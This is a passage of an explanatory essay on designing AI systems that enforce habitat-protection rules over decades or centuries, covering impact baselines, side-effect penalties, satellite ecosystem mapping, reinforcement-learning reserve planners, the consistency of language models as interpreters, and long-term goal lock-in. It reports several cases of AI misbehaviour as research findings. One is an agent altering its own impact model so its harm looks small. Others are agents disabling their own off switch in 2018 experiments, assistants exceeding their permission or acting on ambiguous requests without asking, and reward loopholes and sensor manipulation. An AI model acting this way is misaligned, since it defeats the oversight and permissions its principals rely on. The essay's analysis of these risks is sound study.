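Small differences can grow quickly in weather and wildlife, so a simulated reserve without pumps might suffer a storm that the real one escaped. Comparing the two would then measure the effect of the storm rather than the effect of the pumps. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities across many possible worlds instead. *SafeLife 1.0* does something similar when it scores agents, taking 1,000 states of the world with the agent's actions and 1,000 without them.

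An enforcing AI could simulate the spruce reserve thousands of times without the project. Suppose the results were spread evenly between 25% and 55% cover, the range of the model's estimate. One simulation in six would end at 30% or lower, so cover this low would be fairly common even without the pumps. The AI would clear the owners if the breach test required 95% confidence, but would probably find them in breach if the test required only that a breach be more likely than not. Running more simulations would not narrow the range if it came from ignorance about how spruce responds to heat.

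The AI's finding would also change whenever its model improved. If a better climate model lowered the estimate for the unpumped forest from 40% to 35%, the estimated damage would fall from 10 points to 5 even though the forest had not changed. Naiff and Goel regard this as a neglected problem, and they warn that an agent judged by its own model has an incentive to alter the model so that its impact looks small. The drafters could reduce that risk by having someone other than the AI maintain the model, and by keeping old versions to rerun.

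### Deciding which changes are bad

A baseline gives the AI something to compare with, but it doesn't determine which differences count as harm. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. They conclude that designers must still state what they value.

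Krakovna's team tried to avoid this with relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world have become harder to reach than from the baseline. Suppose the invented valley could still become spruce forest, birch wood, pine forest or grassland if nobody pumped water, and that pumping rules out spruce and birch. Two of the four states are lost, so the penalty is 0.5, whatever trees stand there today. This suits a warming climate because it protects the range of ecosystems that could develop, rather than a list of species. But it gives grassland and ancient forest equal weight, and the team suggested learning different weights from people.

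*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) measures how much an action changes an agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. In small worlds, agents became cautious even when these goals were randomly generated, and the method also worked in more complex worlds based on the same rules as SafeLife. A rule protecting an ecosystem probably couldn't rely on random goals, because a rare moss could die out without affecting the agent's ability to pursue any of them.

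Designers must also choose whether to penalise gains as well as losses. In the 2018 experiments, when agents could disable their own off switch, those penalised only for losses generally did so under the inaction baseline, while those penalised for changes in either direction left it alone. But penalising gains would also discourage improvements to a reserve, such as an increase in its bird population.

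Designers must also set the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the water is worth 50 to the owners and the project would lose 10 points of spruce. Pumping is worthwhile if β is 3, which makes the penalty 30, but not if β is 10, which makes it 100. Krakovna's team tried eight weights in each world and kept the one with the best score on a measure hidden from the agent, but nobody can rerun fifty years of a forest eight times to choose a weight. Lindner and colleagues add that reducing the weight gradually may not help, because an agent can jump from doing nothing to doing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner's method by adjusting the weight during operation, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This is an improvement for frequent small decisions, but a low rate of violations could still include one that destroys the forest.

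Drafters can avoid the weight by forbidding an act outright. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes this approach to AI office assistants. For each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, its researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted every other change as a violation. The check needs no imaginary world, and anyone can rerun it. The researchers note that it measures whether an agent stayed within its permission, not how much harm it did. New York's ban on removing timber and the fixed-place definition work in much the same way. This approach can't detect damage from acts nobody thought to list.

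### Machine maps of ecosystem types

An AI can't compare a reserve with a baseline until it knows what grows there now. To make a map from satellite data, people usually record the vegetation at sample sites, and a program learns which patterns of reflected light and radar go with each label. Labels are much scarcer than satellite images. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella, 2025) presents a Google model that needs fewer of them. The model learns from many kinds of observation to summarise each ten-metre square of land as 64 numbers a year. Similar land gets similar numbers, so a small set of labels can be enough to produce a map. The developers report that the model was the only method to beat its rivals consistently across varied mapping tests without retraining. They have released annual global layers of these numbers for 2017 to 2024.

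The Global Ecosystems Atlas, a project of the intergovernmental Group on Earth Observations, uses this data to help fill gaps between existing maps. It translates national maps into IUCN's typology so that one country's categories match another's. But it maps only the typology's broad third level, so birch could replace all the spruce in the invented valley without changing the valley's colour on the map.

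What counts as a spruce forest still depends on how people label it. Suppose one botanist labels a map square as spruce forest if spruce covers at least a quarter of it, and another requires half. If spruce cover in year fifty is fairly even at 30%, the first botanist's map will show an almost intact forest and the second's almost none, although both used the same satellite data.

The labels also affect which map looks most accurate. In 2022 Zander Venter and colleagues compared three global land-cover maps. Against one set of human-checked samples, the map from the software company Esri scored highest, at 75%, and the European Space Agency's WorldCover scored lowest, at 65%. Against a European set that recorded smaller patches of land, WorldCover came first with 71% and Esri last with 63%. Accuracy also varied widely by class:

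| Kind of land | Average accuracy across the three maps |
|---|---|
| Water | 92% |
| Built-up land | 83% |
| Trees | 81% |
| Crops | 78% |
| Bare ground | 57% |
| Flooded vegetation | 53% |
| Shrubs | 47% |
| Grass | 34% |

Newer models may do better, but these classes are also far broader than the ecosystem types in a typical rule. Telling trees from water is easier than telling a healthy bog from a drying one. An AI could therefore protect lakes fairly reliably but often misjudge heaths, marshes and meadows.

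Errors of this size also distort trends. Suppose a map correctly classifies 80% of squares with spruce and 80% of squares without it. When true cover is 60%, the map will show 56%, because it misses some spruce and wrongly adds some elsewhere. When true cover is 30%, it will show 38%. The AI would report a loss of 18 points instead of 30. Statisticians can correct for this by checking a random sample of squares on the ground, but people have to keep doing these checks.

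### Later years and new places

A map model can also fail outside the places that supplied its labels. In 2020 Pierre Ploton and colleagues tested a model of forest biomass in central Africa. In a standard test, which mixed neighbouring sites into both the training and test data, the model appeared to explain more than half of the variation. In areas far from its training sites, it explained almost none. *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, a benchmark on American farmland, found that models built on the 64 numbers did well with local labels but transferred to new places less well than models built from ordinary satellite measurements.

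Programs can similarly lose accuracy over time. In the WILDS benchmark, published in 2021, a program learned to recognise buildings and land uses in satellite images taken before 2013. Its accuracy was about 60% on images from the same period and 53% on images from 2016 onwards, falling to 32% in Africa, the worst region. The images showed airports and farms rather than ecosystems, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about forests, but the drop happened over only a few years. AlphaEarth's global layers go back only to 2017, so nobody can yet test whether a map based on its numbers would stay accurate for fifty years.

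Retraining would keep the map current, but botanists in year fifty may label thin, dry spruce stands as healthy and pass their shifting baseline on to the AI. The drafters could archive the original labels with photographs and measurements, and ask each new generation of botanists to relabel some of the old sites from those records. Growing disagreement with the original labels would show that botanists' idea of a spruce forest had changed.

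### Choosing reserves with reinforcement learning

Some drafters may want an AI to choose which places to protect as well as guard them. In 2022 Daniele Silvestro and colleagues published CAPTAIN, a program that learns to choose them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It trains in simulated landscapes where many species live under growing human pressure and a changing climate. At each step it spends part of a limited budget on protecting land, the simulation moves forward, and the program receives a reward based on the result. It then applies what it has learned to new landscapes.

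In simulations, CAPTAIN saved more species than choosing land at random or picking the places with the most species. On real data, it also met its targets more reliably than Marxan, a widely used planning program. That comparison is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because Richard Schuster and colleagues showed in 2020 that exact mathematical methods also beat Marxan's search technique. For a permanent rule, the more useful finding is that regular surveys improved the outcome even when they contained the kinds of errors volunteers make. This supports letting an AI revise a network of protected areas as evidence arrives.

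CAPTAIN protected more land but lost more species when the researchers rewarded it for area than when they rewarded it for preventing extinctions. Suppose a country can buy either 400 square kilometres of cheap plateau, where every species also lives elsewhere, or 100 square kilometres of expensive valley with twelve species found nowhere else. Buying the plateau does more to meet a target such as protecting 30% of the land, but it leaves the twelve species unprotected. The group later extended the program to restoration, where the best sites for storing carbon can differ from the best sites for saving species.

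A planner of this kind will pursue whatever objective it is given. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a briefly specified objective will do worse than one that never received it, and will eventually cause a catastrophe. A less capable agent can still do better with the objective than without it. The theorem concerns idealised agents, and CAPTAIN is far less capable than those. But it suggests that drafters should use a score such as species saved to compare proposals that people will review, and be wary of ordering a powerful guardian to maximise it for centuries.

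### Whether language models read a rule the same way twice

Much of a habitat rule will probably still depend on words such as "wild", "natural" and "unavoidable". Language models can interpret such words, and some judges already consult these models. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a later case, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" meant. The answers varied in wording but largely agreed in substance.

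Harder questions produced less agreement. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly asked leading models which side should win each of 500 legal disputes based on real cases, using identical wording and setting the models to be as predictable as possible. The models still changed their answers in roughly a tenth to a half of the disputes, depending on the model. The law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' interpretations also depended heavily on the phrasing of the question and the choice of model. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues reported that changing a question's format could reverse the answer, and that the models' judgments matched ordinary people's only weakly or moderately.

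These studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more consistent. None of the studies was designed around habitat law. Human judges also disagree, as in New York's four-to-two snowmobile ruling, so it would be unfair to expect perfect consistency from a model. But a court publishes a decision that later courts can follow, whereas a model may answer each new case without access to its earlier answers.

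Suppose an enforcing AI, asked whether climate change "directly" caused beetle damage, answers yes in 70% of runs. Across 1,000 identical reserves, about 300 would get a no. If the AI instead ran 21 times for each reserve and took the majority answer, about 97% of the reserves would get a yes. This would make the rulings more consistent without ensuring that they were correct. A lawyer who found a phrasing that lowered the chance of a yes in each run from 70% to 40% could also cut the share of reserves that get a yes from about 97% to about 17%. A solution that takes less computation is to have people settle the question once and require the AI to follow their decision.

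That works only if the AI recognises when a question needs settling, and the office-assistant tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* suggest that models often don't. The 11 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were told to ask a short question whenever a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases. The rate ranged from 20% for the best model to 62% for the worst. On the clear requests, the models exceeded their permission in only 8.4% of runs.

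An enforcing AI that guesses wrong could do more harm than an assistant that forwards the wrong email. It might shut off pumps that a village depends on, or leave them running until the spruce is gone. The drafters could list the words that the AI must never interpret alone, so that it does not have to notice the ambiguity itself. For "directly" and "unavoidable", the AI would gather the evidence, calculate the result under each reading, and leave the choice to a person.

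## Proposals for AI guardians that last for centuries

Relying on a person to interpret the hardest words works only while somebody is available, informed and willing to answer. Some writers have proposed AI guardians that could work for centuries without such help. Nobody has built one, so these proposals are untested arguments about what such a system might do.

### The wildness creator

In 2017 the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis described a hypothetical "wildness creator", a system that sustains wildness "by enhancing nonhuman influences while countering all forms of human influence" (quoted in *Designing Autonomy*, a review of their paper on the blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene). A learning program would control machinery that could sense and alter a place, and would learn on its own which strategies worked. In *Artificial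 Intelligence*, a 2017 article for The Atlantic, Yong imagines it blocking out artificial light, redirecting water, destroying litter and sending drones to cull invasive species.

The three did not recommend building it, and Cantrell told Yong that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek. According to Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell taught, the paper addresses much the same paradox that Eric Katz saw in rewilding, that freeing nature from people takes more interference. Ellis also worried that people who look after wild places end up shaping them to suit their own culture. He gave the example of Australian robots that kill crown-of-thorns starfish to protect coral, although the starfish is native to the reef. A machine that devised its own methods might avoid some of these habits, much as Google's AlphaGo program found moves in the board game Go that no expert would have played.

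The wildness creator would enforce the autonomy of nonhuman processes. This is close to "untrammeled" in the US Wilderness Act, except that the machine would remove human influences instead of only refraining from interference. According to Arias, rewilding now pursues this kind of present-day wildness instead of untouched nature.

This definition still works when species' ranges shift because it contains no species list or reference date. In the invented reserve, the system would shut off the pumps and let birch and pine replace the spruce, because the new trees' seeds arrived without human help. It would also need less evidence about causes than a court does. A judge who sets a fine must decide how much of the spruce loss the pumps caused, but a machine whose only task is to remove human influence can stop the pumps without that estimate.

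Climate change is harder to accommodate, because people are causing it. If the valley warms by 0.03°C a year, a system instructed to counter "all forms" of human influence would have to cool 400 square kilometres of forest by 1.5°C in year 50 and by 3°C in year 100. The spruce might survive, but only while the cooling continued, so the forest would depend on machinery more than a garden does. Cantrell warned Yong that people could end up "heavily managing ecosystems just to take the humanity out of them".

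The drafters could instead limit the system to countering what people do inside the reserve and in its water supply. This rule is usable, but under it the system would do nothing about climate change, the largest human influence on the valley. The rule would also forbid bringing in oak from the south, even if the oak were dying out there.

### Who sets the machine's goals

Inhabiting the Anthropocene compares the wildness creator with a driverless car, which has a clear goal, reaching a destination, and clear constraints, such as staying on the road. The wildness creator has neither. If one species became far more abundant than the rest, the definition would not determine whether the machine could cull it.

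A learning system will settle such questions somehow, perhaps in a way that surprises people. *Cultivated Wildness* (Zhang and Cantrell, 2023) describes a simpler program that researchers at the University of Virginia trained to control the valves of two storm-water ponds in a simulation based on Norfolk, Virginia. They rewarded it for preventing floods and keeping the ponds at a target depth. After rain, it repeatedly opened and closed the valves, which caused small floods downstream but kept the total volume below a threshold. Zhang and Cantrell welcome this as a strategy that human engineers might have missed, though people living downstream might see it as a loophole in the reward.

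Galaz and Mouazen (2017) responded to the wildness creator in the same journal with *“New Wilderness” Requires Algorithmic Transparency*. According to Inhabiting the Anthropocene, they pointed out that choosing among conservation goals, such as saving rare species or keeping common ones abundant, means choosing between values. If the machine learns its own strategy, people may be unable to examine that choice. Simpler tools already have this problem. *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms* warns that programs for choosing protected areas on the high seas favour a narrow set of economic and biodiversity targets, and asks "for what, and for whom" they optimise.

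The three proposers replied in the same issue with *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness* (2017). Transparency and control are separate requirements, since officials might know exactly why a machine was culling deer and still be unable to stop it. Control also fits poorly with the original definition, because a person who can overrule the machine is a human influence, which the machine is meant to counter. Drafters would need to exempt that person's veto explicitly.

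Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that openness about an algorithm's inner workings matters less than the algorithm's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct. That seems right for a landowner who wants to appeal, since a list of the program's internal numbers would be useless to him. But a justification needs an agreed standard of correctness, and people disagree about what that standard should be for the wildness creator.

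Wildlife could also adapt to its guardian. Inhabiting the Anthropocene suggests that species might evolve ways to manipulate the machine into improving their surroundings. If it watered any seedling that looked wilted, plants that wilted early would get more water and leave more offspring, and after enough generations the reserve would be full of early-wilting plants. A guardian that intervened rarely, or only against people, would reduce this effect.

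### Keeping a goal unchanged for a million years

The wildness creator would change its methods as it learned. Other writers ask whether an AI could keep its goal fixed while its methods changed. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed goals and pursue them for at least millions of years. They define AGI roughly as AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has three main steps.

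The first concerns storage. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption per century, and a program repairs the copies at the end of each century. The chance of losing the digit in a given century is 1% with one copy, about 0.03% with three, and about one in 80 million with nine. Keeping the copies on different continents also protects the data from earthquakes and fires.

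The second step is to store an AI interpreter with the text. Writing preserves little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a new technology. An AI could spend years discussing edge cases with a rule's founders before it went into storage. In New York's snowmobile case, Judge Stein had to infer from statutes of the 1890s whether "timber" included small trees. An interpreter that had questioned the delegates of 1894 could have answered that question.

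The third step is to prevent the interpreter from drifting as it gains experience. The institution would start a fresh copy of the original interpreter for each difficult case and tell it only what it needs to know. It could brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer. A majority vote would then remove most random errors, but it would not correct a mistake that all the copies shared.

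Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible. They consider the storage argument solid, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift, so they are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal to their goals. Their longest estimates also assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, while a habitat rule usually has only a government's support. In 1885 the New York legislature promised by statute to keep the forest wild, but it undid that promise within two years, and a perfect copy of the statute would not have prevented this.

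### When a preserved goal no longer fits

A rule can be copied exactly and still become useless if the world changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that religions and political institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged. New York's clause also kept its wording, but the state's judges still disagreed about what it meant.

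*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges the difficulty. A stored interpreter would have to learn what a snowmobile is before it could judge one, and the learning might change its views. The essay asks "what counts as drift and what counts as reacting appropriately to new information?" and answers that this depends on the goal. It offers three signs of drift:

- The informed copy contradicts something that the original rule stated clearly.
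- A less informed copy, given a short and faithful summary, is confident that the informed copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which a copy heard the arguments.

The second sign could also appear when an interpreter has made progress rather than drifted. Suppose drafters had stored an interpreter in 1925, trained on Clements's theory that plant communities are organisms with a natural adult state. Gleason published his best-known attack on that theory a year later. A copy that studied Gleason and the fossil pollen would conclude that the spruce forest had no adult state to return to. A fresh copy given only a summary might well decide that the first copy had abandoned the rule, and the safeguard would then keep the mistaken theory in force.

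Finnveden and colleagues also consider cases "where it remains unclear what the desired behavior is". A cautious institution could choose an imperfect but not catastrophic option, and keep its systems away from the argument or fact that caused the uncertainty. In the extreme, it could halt technological and social progress "to avoid any situation where the original values can't give an unambiguous judgment". They mention this to show that stability is possible, and hope that few institutions would refuse to think. Halting progress would not be enough for a forest guardian. Even if it stopped people from inventing things, the changing climate would still create new cases, including climates that exist nowhere today.

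### Goals stated in concepts that science replaces

A guardian's goal can also stop making sense if the guardian learns that its model of the world was wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents whose goals refer to things in a particular model of the world, or ontology. In one example, an agent is told to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so its goal would no longer refer to anything.

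De Blanc's remedy is to translate the new model into the old one. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ converts each new state into probabilities over old states, then the value of a new state is the expected value of U under those probabilities. The agent looks for translations in both directions that make the models agree as closely as possible about the results of actions and what the sensors will show.

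De Blanc tested this method on a simulated corridor. The agent at first believes that the corridor has four positions, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The best of ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones (0.503 and 0.496). The agent still wanted the right-hand end, as intended. He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones.

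This problem could arise in the spruce valley, where the rule forbids the pumps' owners to make spruce die out. Suppose geneticists discover in year ninety that the trees belong to two species, a common one and a rare one that grows only on wet ground. A translation by structure would probably map both to "spruce", so the pumps could dry out the wet ground and kill every tree of the rare species without breaking the rule. That result is wrong if the drafters meant to prevent extinctions, but right if they wanted a spruce-covered valley. The old model gives no basis for choosing between these purposes, because in it they always required the same thing.

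Hybrids would cause a different problem. Suppose spruce cover is 30% in year fifty, but 8 of those 30 points are crosses with an imported spruce, and the threshold for collapse is 25%. If the hybrids count fully, cover is 30%. If they count half, like the middle of the corridor, it is 26%. If they don't count, it is 22% and the forest has collapsed. De Blanc's method would look at how the hybrids behave and how they register on the sensors. Since they might grow and reflect light just as the native trees do, it could count them fully, even if the drafters objected to foreign genes.

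An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, which keep their meaning when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because the readings only stand in for the world, and the agent may try to manipulate them. A guardian rewarded for green satellite pixels could earn its reward by growing weeds. Drafters would do better to decide in advance what they would want if a listed species proved to be two species, or two proved to be one, and to store the answers and their reasons with the rule.

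No list of such questions will be complete, so a permanent rule needs some means of revision. Each generation can weaken the rule a little if revision is too easy, but the drafters' mistakes will persist if it is too hard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) finds a risk similar to the second in mathematical models of societies that use AI heavily, where values can lock in if the AI's alignment does not adapt. Those models concern human norms, so they support the general worry but are not evidence about forests.

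### Fixed text with stored interpreters

Under this design, nobody may change the wording, and stored copies of an interpreter apply it to new cases. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the systems that do the daily work should defer to a central interpreter when they are unsure, instead of each relying on its own understanding of a complex goal. Every reserve would then get the same answer. Several interpreters could reconcile their answers before issuing one, so that a single faulty interpreter would do less harm.

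The rule is unlikely to weaken gradually, because no legislature or company can negotiate changes to the text. But whoever writes the summary that briefs a fresh copy of the AI can still mislead it by leaving out the dying trees or describing the pumps as flood protection. Giving different copies different summaries helps, provided that the rule's opponents may write some and its defenders others.

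The larger risk is freezing an error, as the example of the 1925 interpreter shows. The drafters could reduce this risk by storing the reasons for the rule along with the ecological knowledge. An interpreter told to protect spruce because it shelters crossbills, and to put the birds first if the two conflict, has some grounds for changing how it applies the rule, but it still can't correct a mistake in the reasons.

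### Scheduled review by people

People could instead review and revise the rule at set dates. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Here, people's decisions at each review would be one of those sources, and the AI would enforce them until the next review.

An error written into the rule lasts only until someone notices it, but people will have many chances to weaken the rule. Suppose they review it every ten years, and each review has an independent 5% chance of gutting it. Over 320 years, the chance that at least one of the 32 reviews guts it is 81%. If two reviews in a row had to agree, as two successive legislatures must in New York, the chance would fall to about 7%. In practice it would be higher, because the drought or lobby that sways one review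 will often still be there for the next. Requiring two reviews would also delay genuine corrections by ten years.

The drafters could also space the reviews further apart as experience accumulates. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the start, and that its founders could grow more confident over centuries about what to fix in place. Reviews in years 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 would cut the chance of a gutted rule to 26%, even without the requirement for two in a row. But in the invented valley, warming alone would stop the spruce from regenerating in about year 88, eight years after one review and 72 years before the next. The AI should therefore be able to call an extra review when its concepts stop working, for instance when its interpreters can't agree or a listed species splits in two. People would decide whether to change the rule, so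 the AI would gain little power by calling a review.

### A fixed purpose with changeable indicators

The third design fixes the rule's purpose, for example "let the valley's living community develop without damage from local human activity", but lets scientists change the measurements used to check whether people are keeping to it. The EU's restoration law similarly separates its targets from its habitat lists.

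A fixed purpose works well under warming if scientists can update the measurements and species lists that serve it. When spruce can no longer regenerate, they can start counting birch seedlings and the species that replace crossbills without changing the purpose. A revised species concept would likewise change the lists but not the purpose. An error in the purpose could not be corrected, but a broad purpose contains fewer factual claims that could prove false.

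Its weakness is that the indicators can replace the purpose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes "value collapse", in which people who rely on AI assistants drift from their full range of values towards thin objectives that are easy to optimise. An agency could similarly replace a survey of spruce seedlings with total tree cover, because satellites measure that cheaply, and then replace tree cover with greenness, because it is cheaper still.

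Small changes between indicators also add up. Suppose each new indicator matches its predecessor in 95% of cases, with disagreements falling at random. After ten replacements, the latest indicator would agree with the first in only about 67% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. As with the archived map labels, the drafters could keep a few hundred cases with the founders' verdicts and test every new indicator against those as well as against its predecessor. Some of these verdicts will eventually turn out to rest on mistaken ecology, so reviewers would need the power to remove them, with published reasons.

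### The designs in the spruce valley

Three events in the invented valley would test the designs differently:

| Event | Fixed text, stored interpreters | Scheduled review | Fixed purpose, changeable indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming stops spruce from regenerating | May keep ordering spruce, unless the founders discussed warming | People can switch to birch, perhaps decades late | Scientists switch indicators at once |
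| Geneticists split the spruce into two species | Interpreters estimate what the founders would have wanted | People decide by the values of their own time | The list gains a species, and its protection depends on the purpose |
| A drought makes the water valuable | The pumps stay illegal | People may legalise the pumps | The agency may choose an indicator that pumping hardly affects |

The designs can be combined so that each guards against a different failure. Stored interpreters could check whether a new indicator still serves the purpose, and people could review the purpose itself, rarely and under strict voting rules. A government determined to take the water could still repeal the whole arrangement.

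Any version that includes review also needs people who know the valley. The ecologist Eric Higgs told Yong that protecting nature has proved possible only where people are invested in caring for their land or its animals, and that the idea of a wildness creator contradicts this. If an AI has run the reserve alone for eighty years, the reviewers will know only what its records contain, and few will be able to tell a bad indicator from a good one. The drafters could have people survey part of the valley on foot every few years without consulting the AI's results. These surveys would be less accurate than the AI's, but reviewers could use them to check its results.
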